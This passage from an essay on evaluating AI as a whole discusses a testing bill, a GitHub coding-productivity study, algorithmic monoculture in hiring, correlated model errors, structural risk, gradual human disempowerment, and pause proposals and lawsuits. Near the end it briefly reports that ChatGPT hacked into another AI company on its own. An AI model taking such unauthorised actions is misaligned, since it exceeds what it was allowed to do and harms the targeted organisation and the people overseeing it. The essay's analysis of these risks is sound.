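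A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would go back to using the model or system as the unit. It would cover any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its developer's revenue. The developer would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying the system, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill would cover company B's model on the same terms as company A's, but it would do little about a small model like o1-mini.

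President Trump has instead tried to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and asked his advisers to draft a national framework that would override many of them. If Congress passed a law that overrode SB 53 and covered only released models, SB 53's duties on internal use would disappear.

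## Judging AI as a whole: effects that no single deployment shows

Even a law that applies to a company as a whole covers only that company. Some effects of AI appear only when many companies and users adopt it at once, and the total effect can be much smaller or much worse than each adopter's own experience suggests.

### From lines of code to software people use

Programming is an example of how a benefit can shrink as the unit of analysis widens. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that edit code while the developer watches; and agents that work on a task unsupervised and return the finished work.

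Because nobody assigned the tools at random, the researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same time a year earlier. They didn't use developers from 2025 with no visible AI use, who might have been using it privately. They then compared each developer's output with that developer's average before adoption. Their preferred figures come from weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over.

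| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. These totals combine effects from different groups (autocomplete users in 2022 and agent users in 2025), so they don't describe any one set of developers.

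People may also adopt a tool just as they get busy. To check this, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, while adopting Docker, a packaging tool, was associated with a lasting rise in commits of about 23 per cent. Commits rose 109 per cent with agents that work alongside the developer, so busy periods could explain only a small part of that rise.

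The gains shrink because people still have to do part of the work at each stage. The researchers model this with

$$G_s = \left[\theta\, G_{s-1}^{\,\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

where $G_{s-1}$ is the factor by which output rises at one stage and $G_s$ is the factor at the next. The weight $\theta$ measures how much a stage depends on the work coming into it, and $\sigma$ measures how easily that work can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are $\theta = 0.75$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, which make $\rho = -3$.

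Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula stage by stage predicts multipliers of 1.54 for files, 1.30 for commits and, after further stages, 1.09 for releases. The measured figures were 1.51, 1.36 and 1.10. If human effort stayed the same, even unlimited code would multiply files by only $0.25^{-1/3}$, or about 1.59. Agents did better than the formula predicts because they also take over some later work, such as preparing pull requests. The gap between growth in code and growth in releases may therefore narrow as AI takes over more stages.

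The gains shrink again when the unit of analysis includes users. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new Chrome extensions more than doubled from its 2023 level. But the total number of ratings or downloads that each month's new releases received in their first three months did not rise in either store, or in Google's Android app store. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79 to 86 per cent.

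Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are worse or whether users have no more attention to give. If attention is the limit, one developer's new users come partly from another's app, and adding up developers' gains overstates the total gain. But downloads are a poor measure of value, because a shopkeeper who builds a stock-keeping app for one shop may gain a lot without affecting the download count. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use.

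Estimates in dollars widen the unit of analysis further, to a national economy. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) puts the value of AI-assisted coding in the United States at $9.6 billion to $14.4 billion a year, at most about 0.05 per cent of the American economy. The researchers trained a classifier to spot AI-written code in over 30 million contributions to open-source projects, then estimated how AI affected programming activity. Coding agents were only months old when they published, so the figure is probably too low for 2026. But the figure measures the value of programming activity, an early stage in producing software, and the value of finished software may have grown by less.

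Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2025 that AI would raise productivity across the American economy by less than 1 per cent in total over ten years. He relied on early studies of AI tools and assumed that AI would profitably take over only a small share of tasks. Both inputs look dated now, but the reasoning behind such low figures has held up better. Demirer and colleagues cite the result that fully automating tasks that make up a share $s$ of spending multiplies output by at most $1/(1-s)$, provided those tasks and the remaining ones are hard to substitute for each other. If $s$ is a fifth, output can rise by at most 25 per cent, however good the AI is.

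### How a better algorithm can produce worse hiring

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can do harm even when nothing fails. The usual worry is that the algorithm will fail everywhere at once.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking if both use it. A randomly chosen firm hires the top candidate on its ranking, and then the other firm hires the highest remaining candidate on its own.

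The smallest case has three candidates, A, B and C, from best to worst. In one version of the model, the probability of a ranking is proportional to $\varphi^{-d}$, where $d$ is the number of pairs in the wrong order and $\varphi$ is the evaluator's accuracy. Suppose $\varphi$ is 2 for the human evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm. For a human evaluator, the rankings ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA then have probabilities of 8, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1 in 21. Suppose also that B and C are worth almost nothing compared with A, so all that matters is whether either firm hires A.

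1. A human evaluator puts A first in 12 cases out of 21, or 57.1 per cent. The algorithm does so 60.2 per cent of the time, so it is the better judge.
2. If both firms use people and the first firm misses A, the second firm's evaluator takes a fresh look and picks A 73.0 per cent of the time. One of the firms hires A in 88.4 per cent of cases.
3. If both firms use the algorithm and the first firm misses A, the second firm is stuck with the same faulty ranking. It gets A only if A came second, which happens in 68.8 per cent of these cases. One of the firms hires A in 87.6 per cent of cases.

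The next table shows a firm's chance of getting A before it knows who will hire first.

| | Rival uses a person | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a person | 44.2% | 43.1% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.3% | 43.8% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it, and each ends up with a 43.8 per cent chance instead of 44.2 per cent. An auditor who tested the algorithm at either firm would correctly find that it improved that firm's hiring.

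The loss here is tiny, and the losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are mostly modest too. In one, the firms' total value falls by about 4 per cent, and in another, with three firms, each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. The effect vanishes under another common model of ranking errors, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm is worth sharing. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved a limit on the loss for any number of firms (this Kleinberg is Robert, not Jon). If candidates' values are never negative and rankings are more often right than wrong, the best possible total is at most twice what firms get when each chooses for itself. They find this reassuring, though it still allows a loss of up to half the best possible total.

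Firms might avoid the problem by buying from different AI companies, but only if those companies' models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even models that erred independently would agree more than 33 per cent of the time. But the more accurate the models were, the more their errors matched, even when they came from different companies.

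Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, though on different questions.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, using real résumés. Each firm picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. That share would have been about 0.3 per cent if firms had ranked applicants at random, and 75 per cent if they had all used one model. Some of the gap between 20 and 0.3 per cent is to be expected, since good recruiters should also agree that some applicants don't suit the job, so the simulation doesn't show how many of the rejected applicants deserved an interview. It does show that one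 firm's rejection partly predicts the next firm's, which matters to applicants and can't be seen by auditing any single firm.

### Sensible decisions that add up badly

Monoculture is one case of a wider problem. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) noticed that most discussions divided risks into misuse, where someone intends harm, and accidents, where a system misbehaves. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. The paper adds structural risk, in which a technology changes people's incentives so that competent, well-meaning decisions become dangerous.

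Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the railway before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, so a defensive step by one government alarmed the others. The trains worked as intended. Historians still debate how much the railways contributed to the war, but the mechanism is clear. For AI, Zwetsloot and Dafoe consider systems that could track an enemy's submarines and missiles. A government that expects to lose its ability to retaliate has a reason to strike early in a crisis, and the war that follows might involve no AI. A reviewer who checked only whether the tracking system was accurate and secure would miss this risk.

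One test for a structural risk is whether it would fall much if a single actor behaved better. If a careful company or country would simply lose its place to a less careful one, the remedy has to bind all the competitors. Critics can fairly object that most disasters mix malice, incompetence and bad incentives, so the category has no clear boundary. This makes the category awkward for sorting harms, but an analyst can still use it to look for causes that a review of one product would miss. The National Academies committee similarly asked the FDA to consider how each new opioid would change the market for the others.

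*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future without a hostile AI or a sudden leap in capability. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI makes a reasonable choice, and so does a ministry that lets AI draft its rules. But a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less need to please its citizens, who then have less power to insist on rules that would protect their place in the economy. Each step may pass a fair cost-benefit test, just as each chemical in a harmful mixture may be below its own safe limit.

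One objection is that a gradual process gives people time to respond. Voters have restrained powerful industries before, and they can do so again while they still have influence. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people are losing that influence, and that a country which holds back may fall behind its rivals. This answer is much weaker now, when voters can still change the law, than it would be late in the process.

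*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a different objection, that such scenarios assume technical progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That assumption needs an argument, because chip factories, power grids and research laboratories rely on the institutions that are supposed to be decaying. It is also hard to say what evidence would count against the theory, since each early step looks like ordinary automation. Researchers could at least track wages as a share of income, or how far governments depend on taxing work, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves call for more data.

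### Whether anyone can decide about AI as a whole

These effects are a reason to judge AI as a whole, but a judgment is of little practical use unless someone can act on it, and nobody is choosing between all AI and none. "AI" covers spam filters, Penda's clinic tool, nudification apps and models that write working exploits, and no government can control them all with a single policy. A single verdict would also average over these uses, so someone who concluded that AI did slightly more good than harm would still not know whether to approve any particular one.

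Some proposals come close to addressing AI as a whole. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that some heads of AI companies have since supported slowing down so that safety measures can catch up. A treaty could bind governments as well as companies. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to the Montreal Protocol, under which rival countries together phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

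On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to halt AI development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They rely on California's law against unfair competition and cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and AI that improves itself. The court had not ruled when the case was reported.

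Reporters describe the unit differently. Swenson writes that the groups want to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, which could include a small model for reading X-rays. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes a halt to frontier development, which would not cover that model. In either case, an order would bind only the defendants, so developers elsewhere, including in China, could continue. The order's net benefit would depend on how much of the halted work they took over.

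None of these proposals requires a verdict on AI as a whole. A pause on training new frontier models would leave today's models running, so programmers and clinicians would keep their current benefits. The relevant comparison is between training new models now and training them later or under stricter conditions. Someone who believes that AI has done far more good than harm can still support a pause, and someone who believes it has done far more harm can oppose one because a worse developer would take the lead.

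### Slow institutions and the risk of extinction

The dispute over pauses depends partly on how quickly AI can change the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) chart the main positions by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. Many AI executives emphasise AI's power but give little weight to the bottlenecks when they predict a century of progress in a few years. Kapoor and colleagues aim to take both seriously. They expect broad benefits, but think these will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change.

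This builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. If they are right, society mostly meets AI one use at a time, and hospitals, courts and regulators have chances to correct mistakes as they go. The three authors therefore favour many kinds of defence besides making AI systems pursue the right goals. They think resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, is the most neglected. The best evidence for their view is the coding study, in which a seventeenfold rise in code produced only 30 per cent more releases, even though programming is among the fields where AI has advanced furthest.

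People who put extinction first reply that adding up the effects of each use of AI leaves out the risk that humanity ends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that continuing AI development at its current speed adds a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that a five-year delay would remove that risk. The delay saves 80 million lives on average. Suppose it also postpones treatments that would have saved 2 million people a year, so 10 million lives are lost. The delay is clearly worth it. If the added risk is 0.1 per cent, the delay saves only 8 million lives and is no longer worth it, unless the sum also counts people who have not been born yet. Extinction also differs from other harms because regulators normally learn from mistakes, and nobody would survive to correct this one.

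The weakness of this argument is that nobody has measured the probability. The verdict above changes somewhere between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and no evidence can currently show which side of that threshold the true probability is on. An advocate could also justify stopping almost anything by attaching a small chance of extinction to it. And a delay might not remove the risk at all if the least careful developers carried on regardless.

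But the coding study is less reassuring about catastrophe than about ordinary disruption. Someone has to review a release's code, approve it and persuade people to use it, and any of these steps can delay the benefit. An attacker doesn't need this cooperation and may need only one unpatched flaw. Swenson reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's ChatGPT hacked into another AI company on its own, and no institution had to adopt it first. Kapoor and colleagues can answer that attacks face obstacles too, and that by resilience they mean building more of them. The maintainers who patched flaws found by Project Glasswing were building such obstacles, though they could not keep up with the model.
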